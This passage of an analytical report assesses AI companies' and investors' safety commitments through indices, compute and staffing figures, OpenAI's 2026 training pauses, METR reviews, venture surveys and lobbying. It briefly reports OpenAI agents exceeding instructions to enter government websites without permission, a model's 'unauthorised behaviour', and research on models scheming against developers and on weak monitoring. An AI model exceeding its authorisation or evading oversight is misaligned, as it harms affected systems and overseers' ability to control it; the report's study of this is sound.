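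The last two columns are the best comparison because the July 2026 edition kept all 35 earlier indicators and added two, one on military use of AI and one on how companies respond to serious incidents. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower and Meta scored higher. The top three companies' scores fell by 0.07 points or less, which is too little to mean much, since two reviewers had left the panel, one had joined, and each could weight the indicators as they liked. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C.

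The larger score changes partly reflect which companies answered the institute's questionnaire. Meta answered in 2026 but not in December 2025, while xAI, whose score almost halved, answered only in December 2025. Answering is one of the indicators, and it also gives the panel more to credit. Questionnaire responses don't explain all of the changes, because Meta also published a fuller safety framework in April 2026, and DeepSeek, which answered neither time, lost more than xAI.

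Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July edition as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The companies' documents support that claim more than the grades do. Meta had joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in weakening its promises, replacing an instruction to stop at its highest danger threshold with one to develop "with mitigations".

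No company scored above a D+ in December 2024, December 2025 or July 2026 for what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI. The institute thinks the companies are moving much too fast, so low grades are to be expected, and one indicator rewards firms for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised. But academics such as Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, assign the grades, and the institute's views can't easily explain why the grades stayed flat.

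The institute also asked companies how far they had put their own safety frameworks into practice. Google DeepMind said it had done so fully, and Anthropic and Meta said they had done so substantially. OpenAI, which published its first framework in December 2023, said implementation was still in progress.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

It is hard to hold a company to its promises when it discloses little. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by a Stanford-led team, scored ten developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, such as training data, computing power and the effects of release. The average score was 37 out of 100. It rose to 58 in 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that it had fallen to about 41.

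The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the first, but the researchers asked companies for reports instead of looking for public information themselves, as they had in 2023. On average, each company disclosed something new on about 17 indicators. Disclosure increased largely because the researchers asked for it.

The fall in 2025 is less certain. Stanford University (2025) notes that this edition was the first to change the indicators and that it added four companies. Wan and colleagues report that six companies scored in both years lost points: Mistral 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The smaller losses could easily come from the new indicators. Mistral's loss is also ambiguous, because the company submitted a report in 2024 but left the researchers to find the evidence in 2025. Meta cooperated in both years and still lost almost half its score, which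 makes a real retreat more likely. The firmest evidence is of specific items that a company stopped disclosing. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024, but not in 2025, how much computing power and energy it used for training.

This index covers AI risk broadly, so a high score doesn't show that a company is concerned about catastrophe. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while the members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the middle.

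### Computing power: 20% and 6%

Computing power is probably the best measure of what an AI company gives up for safety, because every chip that runs a safety experiment could instead be training or running a product. Two companies have given percentages for safety's share of their computing power.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving its 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for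 chips. If that report is accurate, OpenAI broke its promise, but the company published no figures that would confirm or refute it.

Anthropic says about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week of July 2026. That is less than a third of the percentage OpenAI promised, but the two percentages measure different things.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as safety | One team's work on controlling superhuman AI | Whatever Anthropic classes as safety research |
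| Percentage of what | All computing power secured by July 2023 | Computing used for AI research |
| Period | Four years | One week |
| Kind of claim | A promise | A report by the company on itself |

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips for 100 units of computing a year. Its promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units spread across all four, which is five a year. OpenAI never made clear which. Now suppose that Anthropic in 2026 uses 1,000 units a year, 400 of them for research. Its 6% comes to 24 units a year, more than OpenAI's 20% on either reading. But that is only 2.4% of all the computing Anthropic uses, because the 6% covers only research and the other 600 units serve customers.

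So the figures can't show whether the industry's effort has grown or shrunk. That comparison would need the same company's share on at least two dates, calculated the same way. One week may also be unusual, especially if a large training run started or finished then.

### Staff, publications and grants

Companies disclose even less about how many people work on safety. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the questionnaire, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that deals with immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

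The best-known count of OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there. He told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the safety of human-level AI had dropped from about 30 to about 16. That October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. A closed team's work may continue elsewhere in the company, and in 2026 OpenAI listed groups working on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), on oversight and control, and on models that scheme against their developers. There are no totals for the more recent departures. Business Today's *2026 public debut* mentions "widespread resignations" among safety researchers that year but gives no number.

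Publications are easier to count. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman began a list of companies' published work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and the Future of Life Institute extended it. The list leaves out papers on making models more capable.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
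| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All five | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The list has no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The number of papers nearly doubled in 2024 and then levelled off, although 24 papers in five months is a rate of about 58 a year. Anthropic accounts for most of the growth since 2023, while Google DeepMind published fewer papers each year until 2026. These companies have grown greatly since 2023, so a flat count probably means a smaller share of their work goes into published safety research. Nobody has the totals needed to calculate that share, and a short technical note counts the same as a year-long project.

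Companies also pay for outside research. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an alignment research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has promised $25 billion for curing disease and "AI resilience", and said in March that it would invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. That could far exceed every other sum in this section, but the foundation has not said how it will divide the money, and resilience includes topics such as young people's safety online as well as catastrophic risk.

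### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on models that OpenAI was preparing for release. The company used the time to tighten security and expand monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

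OpenAI's two reasons were the July attack on Hugging Face and early results suggesting that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. The company's Preparedness Framework says that it will halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is probably the clearest public case of a frontier AI company acting on a promise to stop, and OpenAI did so on a preliminary finding, before the framework strictly required it to.

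A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

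These actions also have less flattering explanations. A company whose models have just broken into another firm's computers has to repair its test environments anyway, if only to limit its legal liability. Customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions, so holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have been ordinary quality control. The delay also became public the day before technology executives met President Trump at the White House, when looking responsible was especially useful. OpenAI hasn't said what the pauses cost.

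The pauses did put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, though. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the August pause with Meta's acceleration, and Anthropic cited the same problem of losing ground to a rival when it dropped its own promise to stop. An indifferent company could have repaired its security without suspending its largest training run. The pauses are therefore better evidence of concern than anything OpenAI signed in 2023, but they followed two embarrassing incidents, and it's unclear what the company would have done without them.

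### The postponed share sale

On 12 September Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying "not 2026" and speaking of what safety and alignment would require. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) presented the decision as putting safety first.

OpenAI had been considering a delay to its listing for months, so safety may not have been the only reason for it. If it had been, the delay would be an unusually expensive signal of commitment to safety, because the sale might have valued the company at a trillion dollars. Business Today notes that The New York Times had reported in June that the company might wait until 2027, when markets were volatile and shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX had fallen sharply. In August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that a listing could come in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing strongly,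 according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) renunță la listarea la bursă în 2026*. Hetzscholdt's thinly sourced newsletter article, *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (2026), also cites mounting losses and the cost of data centres.

If OpenAI was already likely to wait until 2027, it gave up almost nothing by citing safety, and doing so made a commercial decision look principled. Altman may still have been sincere, since safety could have decided a close call. Anthropic, whose chief executive published his call for a slowdown the same day, went ahead with its own listing. That is compatible with calling for a slowdown, because selling shares doesn't require a company to train models faster. But of the two companies, only OpenAI can claim to have postponed a listing for safety's sake.

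Anthropic's clearest sacrifice in 2026 was a Pentagon contract. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company, worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Because the customer and the loss are identifiable, this sacrifice is easier to assess than a delay of unknown cost. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would act on the risk of losing control over AI, and the institute's panel still criticised the company for other military engagements.

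### What METR could check

Anthropic published the second of its promised Risk Reports in August 2026, within the deadline. A blogger who read all 186 pages noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards, an automated filter, that it had earlier failed to notice, and it revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

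METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to material the public can't see. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

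METR's October 2026 review assessed Anthropic's claim in its August report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

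METR's special access let it follow Anthropic's reasoning and read examples that the company had withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even with that access, METR could not establish whether the models were aligned.

That finding about monitoring also affects how to read the scores. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had published, and the AI Safety Index relies mainly on public documents and companies' own answers. In the one case where an outsider compared the public and private versions of a safety claim in detail, relying on the public version would have overrated the company. Critics usually worry that such methods underrate firms that keep good work private.

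Access of this kind still depends largely on the company. As of April 2026, Anthropic's policy required an outside review only when a Risk Report covered highly capable models and left out information that an independent researcher would consider important. Anthropic's executives, board or trustees decide whether a report meets these conditions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside authority when its tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for acceptable risk.

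## Have venture capitalists become more or less receptive to safety arguments?

A young AI company needs investors more than it needs outside evaluators such as METR, so venture capitalists could insist on the caution and access that evaluators have to request. Some of the first investors in DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to use their money this way.

### Investors who feared AI

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded the internet calling service Skype, made a fortune from its sale. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* traces his concern about AI to March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Tallinn later invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, explaining, "I want to displace money that doesn't care".

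An investor worried about AI safety can take the place of an indifferent one because a start-up sells only a limited number of shares in each funding round. The worried investor also gets a hearing from the founders and perhaps a vote or a board seat. How much that achieves depends partly on the size of the stake. Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board, but his fund joined after the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 ended whatever influence those shares gave him.

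Tallinn had a larger role at Anthropic, where he led the first funding round. Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for research on AI systems that people can steer and understand. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Tallinn didn't take a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work.

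The next round, in 2022, raised $580 million. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as its lead investor, and Tallinn took part again. FTX put in $500 million, about 86% of the round, for non-voting shares. The exchange collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake to repay creditors. A stake bought by an investor concerned about safety can therefore pass to ordinary investors if the original owner gets into financial trouble.

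Conventional venture capital arrived with the third round, in 2023, when Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board.

### Did their money speed up the race?

Tallinn saw the main objection to his strategy from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor gives the existing ones a reason to hurry. In the same interview, given after the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, he said that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded hadn't signed the letter, though Anthropic said its policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious laboratory, but he doubted that anyone should be doing such work and wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

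Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly because owning shares might have biased his judgement.

Tallinn has since accepted the criticism as fair but defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that Anthropic's founders would have raised the money anyway, perhaps on better terms, and went to sympathetic investors because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. His shares are also a kind of hedge, because if AI advances quickly, they gain value just when safety research most needs donations.

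Tallinn concedes that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money from the hedge may arrive too late if AI advances very quickly. The claim that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway also weakens the original case for investing. If plenty of investors are indifferent to safety, keeping them out of one round doesn't keep them out of the next. That is roughly what happened at Anthropic, where investors like Tallinn dominated two rounds before conventional funds came in. If others would have supplied the money, these early investments probably did little to speed up the AI race or restrain it.

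### The split of late 2023

Most venture capitalists never shared Tallinn's worry. He thinks this is because investors almost never meet a start-up that might do more harm than good, so they habitually assume new technology helps and see no reason to treat AI as an exception. It is also harder to raise a fund while admitting such doubts. Tallinn is explaining people he disagrees with, but his account fits what happened when the argument became public in 2023.

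Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out the hostile position most fully. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error, arguing that AI is a machine with no wants of its own. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology. He also argued there that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Here he engages with safety concerns on their own terms, by comparing deaths with deaths, but he assumes that the danger from AI is negligible, which is the point in dispute.

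On 14 November a group of investors took a friendlier line. Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit founded by Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst and two former executives of the payments company Stripe, announced a set of voluntary commitments alongside the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) counted 35 initial signatories, including General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Felicis, Bain Capital, IVP and Lux Capital. They promised to encourage the start-ups they backed to:

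- get the whole organisation to support responsible AI, including through internal governance;
- be open about how they build and use AI;
- forecast its risks and benefits;
- audit and test products for safety;
- keep making improvements.

A longer how-to guide suggested ways to set up a responsible-AI team and run safety tests. None of the five points required an investor to turn down a deal or a start-up to delay a product. The organisers argued largely on commercial grounds. Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use for startups* (2023) reports their view that start-ups need customers' trust and that investors will avoid companies that can't promise responsible use.

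Although the commitments were mild, they provoked a backlash. Andreessen reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not," according to Government Technology. PYMNTS (2023) reports that some founders cancelled meetings with signatories, and that the head of one blockchain company thanked the group for a "very helpful list to not accept money from". Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected more substantially that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model, because it has no fixed use to test for, and that trying is likely to make things worse. Taneja replied the next day in a notably softer tone, stressing the value of open-source AI and the need to avoid bad regulation.

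The signatories were not typical of the most active investors in the field. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty to protect human rights* (2023) looked at 12 leading American venture firms and start-up accelerators and found that three mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology. At least two of the 12, General Catalyst and Insight Partners, had signed the new commitments. Amnesty was assessing respect for human rights, so its low count is weak evidence of the firms' views on catastrophe.

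### What became of the commitments

The number of signatories grew quickly. By early 2024 there were more than 100, including companies as well as funds, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*. The firm expected signatories to start asking start-ups for testing plans and risk forecasts before investing.

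At least one signatory, Radical Ventures, published a free framework for checking how responsibly an AI company behaves, which it developed with Canada's Vector Institute, and invited other investors to share redacted cases. In a statement to the US Senate (*Teresa Carlson Statement*), General Catalyst instead presented the commitments as evidence of its leading role in policy. The statement also described the firm's investments in defence companies such as Germany's Helsing.

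An early plan, Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview*, described the guide as an "accountability mechanism", but the version that investors signed left enforcement to them and the start-ups. The organisation's list of published resources, which runs to mid-2025, includes playbooks on elections and treasury management but, judging by the titles, no check on whether anyone kept the commitments. The episode therefore shows that many investors were willing to support responsible AI publicly in 2023, but doing so had almost no downside for them beyond annoying some founders.

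Opponents put in more effort. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) describes Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a particularly forceful voice among the venture capitalists who fought a California safety bill that year.

### The Reframe Venture survey

The most detailed evidence on venture capitalists' views since then comes from Reframe Venture, which trains funds in responsible investing. Reframe Venture, Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. They also interviewed 30 venture capitalists and limited partners, the institutions that supply a fund's money. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents, and 83% of those with more than five years' experience, thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were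 more likely to succeed financially.

Their own firms had done much less about it. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, written by the survey's lead researcher, Oliver Nixon, adds several figures:

| Survey question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| See significant opportunity in tools that make AI trustworthy | 91% |
| Worry that AI could disempower its users | 84% |
| Think their firm has enough expertise on responsible AI | 27% |
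| Rate their firm's assessment of AI risk as "good" | 14% |

Fewer than half of the survey's respondents included responsible AI in due diligence, the checks a fund makes before it invests, according to the trade body UK Private Capital (2026). The gap between belief and practice is probably the survey's most reliable finding, because respondents had no obvious reason to understate their own firms' abilities. However, the organisers sell training that would improve those abilities.

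The 73% figure is much less reliable because of how the organisers found their respondents. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025), a newsletter, invited "all VCs" to fill in an anonymous online form and pass it on to colleagues. Fifty had responded by early December, and only six more did before the survey closed, well short of the 100 the organisers had hoped for. People who read a newsletter about responsible investing are more likely than most to think that responsible investing pays. This selection bias affects much of the evidence on this subject.

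The sample is also small. It had 56 investors, so the 73% represents about 41 people. Even if the organisers had picked the investors at random, the margin of error would have been about 12 percentage points in either direction. The survey was the first of its kind, so it can't show whether investors became more receptive.

"Responsible AI" also has little to do with AI safety in the narrow sense. The survey asked how firms assess where a model's data comes from, how much a product depends on other companies' models, and how it is governed, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI*. The newsletter that recruited respondents also advertised a beginner's guide to AI with "no superintelligence talk". The worry about disempowerment sounds closer to a worry about loss of control, but Nixon describes it as an operational challenge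 and a social risk, and criticises non-profits for concentrating on frontier risks instead of practical guidance on using AI. A respondent could therefore agree with every statement in the table and still dismiss the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

The survey is more informative about why investors might pay attention. Big corporate customers have begun to ask whether AI products are reliable and how they handle data, so a start-up with good answers can sell more. Pressure also comes from limited partners, the institutions that supply venture capitalists' money. Fehlinger (2025), in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI & Data*, found that 75% of limited partners surveyed saw harm from AI and data as a significant long-term investment risk. About half of Nixon's respondents expected the subject to come up when they next raised a fund. Venture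 capitalists who face questions about AI risk every few years will learn to answer them, but this may not change how they invest.

### Money for safety start-ups

Investments are stronger evidence of investors' views than survey answers because they put money at risk. Since 2024, three young companies whose work is relevant to safety in the narrow sense have raised large sums. The figures for Irregular and for Goodfire's latest round come from New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), a list of deals by a publisher that sells market reports.

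| Company | What it does | Money raised | Backers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Studies what happens inside models, so that people can understand and edit their behaviour | $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025, $150 million in February 2026 | Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, Anthropic, B Capital |
| Irregular | Tests frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks | $80 million, announced in September 2025 | Sequoia Capital, Redpoint |
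| Safe Superintelligence | Aims to build superintelligence safely, with no other product first | $1 billion in 2024, reportedly $2 billion more in 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital |

Goodfire's growth is the most interesting because its product had no established market in 2024. Investors had to believe either that understanding models would matter a lot or that customers would soon pay for it.

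Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* (2025) explains why the firm led Irregular's funding. Irregular's founder, Dan Lahav, had shown the partners an AI agent getting past standard security software in a test environment, which most people then thought impossible. The company worked inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was already earning millions in revenue. Sequoia evidently took the danger seriously, but it praised Irregular as an "indispensable partner in the race toward AGI" (AI that matches people at most tasks) and did not suggest that the race might be a mistake.

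Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify. Ilya Sutskever founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, where he had led the superalignment team, and safety is in its name. But it is also trying to build superintelligence, the technology that safety advocates fear most. Andreessen Horowitz's investment is therefore poor evidence that the firm had changed its mind since the manifesto, because an investor who thinks the danger is imaginary would still have reason to back a famous scientist who might succeed.

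There are also specialist funds. Nixon names two: ex/ante, which invests in privacy, security and reliable information, and Juniper Ventures, which looks for companies that make AI secure and beneficial. Many of the specialist AI funds have less than $100 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *Beyond the hype*, so a typical one is smaller than Goodfire's last round. Most of the large sums have come from general venture firms.

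### How much of it is safety?

Companies that work mainly on reducing harm from AI raised $369 million from share sales in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first months of 2026, according to New Market Pitch, which counts disclosed sales of at least $300,000. These totals depend heavily on which companies New Market Pitch includes, so they are only tentative evidence that interest is growing rapidly.

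LMArena is the largest doubtful case. Its website ranks AI models by having people compare answers from two of them and vote for the better one. The rankings measure people's preferences, which are only loosely connected with safety, so a model could rise in them while becoming more dangerous. LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026.

Airia, which helps companies manage the AI tools their staff use, is also doubtful evidence that venture capitalists are receptive to safety arguments, but for a different reason. Its $100 million came from its own co-founder, so it did not need to persuade them to invest.

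The table shows how removing these companies changes the total. The last row keeps only Goodfire and Irregular, and adds the $50 million that Goodfire raised in 2025, which New Market Pitch left out. The percentages assume that investors put $200 billion into AI companies of all kinds in 2025, a round figure towards the low end of published estimates.

| What counts as "AI safety" | 2025 | Share of AI venture funding, 2025 | Early 2026 |
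|---|---|---|---|
| Every company on the list | $626 million | 0.31% | $439 million |
| All except LMArena | $526 million | 0.26% | $289 million |
| All except LMArena and Airia | $426 million | 0.21% | $289 million |
| Goodfire and Irregular only | $130 million | 0.07% | $150 million |

The last row is a matter of judgement, and someone else might add Virtue AI, which attacks its customers' AI systems to find weaknesses and raised $30 million in 2025. But most companies on the list protect businesses from leaked data, manipulated chatbots or employees using unapproved software. These are real problems and count as AI risks in the broad sense.

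A looser definition moves the total much further in the other direction. New Market Pitch excludes companies that train frontier models, such as Safe Superintelligence, whose $2 billion would more than quadruple the figure for 2025. Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company" when it announced its first round, and it raised $13 billion in September 2025 alone. Counting both companies would bring the year's total to more than $15 billion, over a hundred times the figure in the last row.

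The publisher's two counts also differ. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* (2026) includes quarterly figures that add up to $544 million for 2025. It omits Irregular and LMArena's first round but includes companies missing from the other list, such as Keycard, which controls what AI agents may access.

The growth estimate is just as sensitive to small choices. New Market Pitch says that funding more than quadrupled, from $96 million in the period to May 2025 to $439 million in the same period of 2026. But its list dates three further rounds to May 2025, including LMArena's $100 million. Including them raises the earlier figure to about $215 million, which means that funding only doubled. The $96 million is correct if the period ends in April. If LMArena is left out of both years and Goodfire's missing round is added, funding rose by between 75% and 100%,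 depending on the month in which the period ends.

That is still a substantial increase, and it is probably the best evidence that venture capitalists have become more interested in safety as a business. But safety's share of their money may not have risen. If investors put more than about $140 billion into AI in the first five months of 2026, the full list's share fell below its 2025 level of 0.31%, even though its total rose. A few giant rounds for frontier AI companies could account for that much.

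### Rival camps, shared investments

Venture capitalists have not become more receptive as a group. Their public positions diverged in 2023, when some signed the commitments and others denounced them, and there is no good evidence that either side has since won over the other. David Sacks's hostile reply to Amodei in September 2026 expresses much the same position as Andreessen's manifesto.

However, firms from both camps invest in some of the same companies. Insight Partners signed the 2023 commitments, and in July 2025 it and Andreessen Horowitz both backed Promptfoo, which tests AI applications for security flaws. Felicis, another signatory, joined Andreessen Horowitz in LMArena's 2026 round. A firm can reject AI safety rules, which impose costs on the rest of its portfolio, and still invest in companies that sell safety tools.

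Venture capitalists can invest more in safety start-ups without coming to agree with people like Tallinn. A company that monitors AI agents earns more as businesses use more agents, so its investors have no reason to want fewer of them. Fehlinger, writing in ImpactAlpha, approves of the change, saying the debate is "no longer only about transparency, alignment, or safety" and increasingly about strategic necessity, by which he means customers' demand for systems they can control. Tallinn had wanted investors who would accept slower progress to avoid a catastrophe, and he was already disappointed in 2023. The venture capitalists who have since moved towards safety have mostly done so where they didn't have to accept slower progress.

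## What does political spending by investors and AI companies show?

Investors can ignore a voluntary commitment, but a safety law would bind the companies they own, which gives them a reason to spend money on politics. Spending for or against such a law is evidence that donors care about the outcome, but their motive is often unclear. Donors who spend money to defeat a safety law may accept that the danger is real but consider the law a bad remedy, or they may just want to protect their shares.

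### California's SB 1047

The first large fight began in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill required developers of the most expensive models to test whether the models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack public infrastructure. It exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. The table draws on the companies' own letters and on The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

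| Company or group | Position | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | The bill would burden start-ups and open-source developers while Chinese companies caught up |
| Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, and more than 130 founders | Opposed | Vague wording could "kill California tech" |
| Meta | Opposed | Developers would stop releasing free models for fear of liability |
| Google | Opposed | California would become one of the worst places to develop AI |
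| OpenAI | Opposed | The federal government should regulate matters of national security |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Catastrophic risk is real, but the original enforcement was too rigid |

Investors also backed some of the bill's supporters. Fortune (2024) reports that these supporters included the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funds, and groups backed by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

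Much of the argument was about which developers the law would cover. Wiener said the $100 million threshold protected start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, replied that several of its start-ups had raised more than that to train models. It also pointed out that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that used a sixteenth of the bill's computing limit in 2024 would reach the limit two years later. This was a reasonable objection to a fixed threshold, though raising the threshold over time would have addressed it.

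Other objections were weaker. Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The criminal penalty was for perjury, so developers could go to jail only for lying to the state. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury requires wilful conduct but argued that risk estimates are so imprecise that honest executives would still be afraid to sign them.

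OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on 21 August. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle dangers such as biological weapons, and that state laws would produce a confusing patchwork. Anthropic (2024) agreed that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time, since it expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

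Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Anthropic's doubts that Congress would act soon have held up well, since more than two years later its chief executive was still proposing what a federal law should contain.

### One national rule or many state ones

After the veto, companies argued less about any single bill and more about whether states should regulate advanced AI at all. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to align its rules with federal standards. In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, the company warned that Chinese companies would benefit if inconsistent state laws slowed their American competitors. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower law California passed that September.

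In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban never became law. Anthropic opposed federal pre-emption, in which a national rule overrides state laws. OpenAI and Google had emphasised competition with China in submissions to the White House that March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats such language as part of a wider case for removing safeguards.

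That case combines two claims. The first is that companies need a single set of rules, which is plausible, but those rules could be strict. The second is that America needs light rules to stay ahead of China. Abiri objects that a lead gained through deregulation doesn't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But someone who wants light rules could use the same figures to argue that China is catching up and America can't risk slowing down. The 2025 ban would have stopped states from regulating without setting a national safety standard, so it would have addressed only the second claim.

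### The super PACs

Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Its donors include the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Its American Mission arm supports Republicans, and its Think Big arm supports Democrats.

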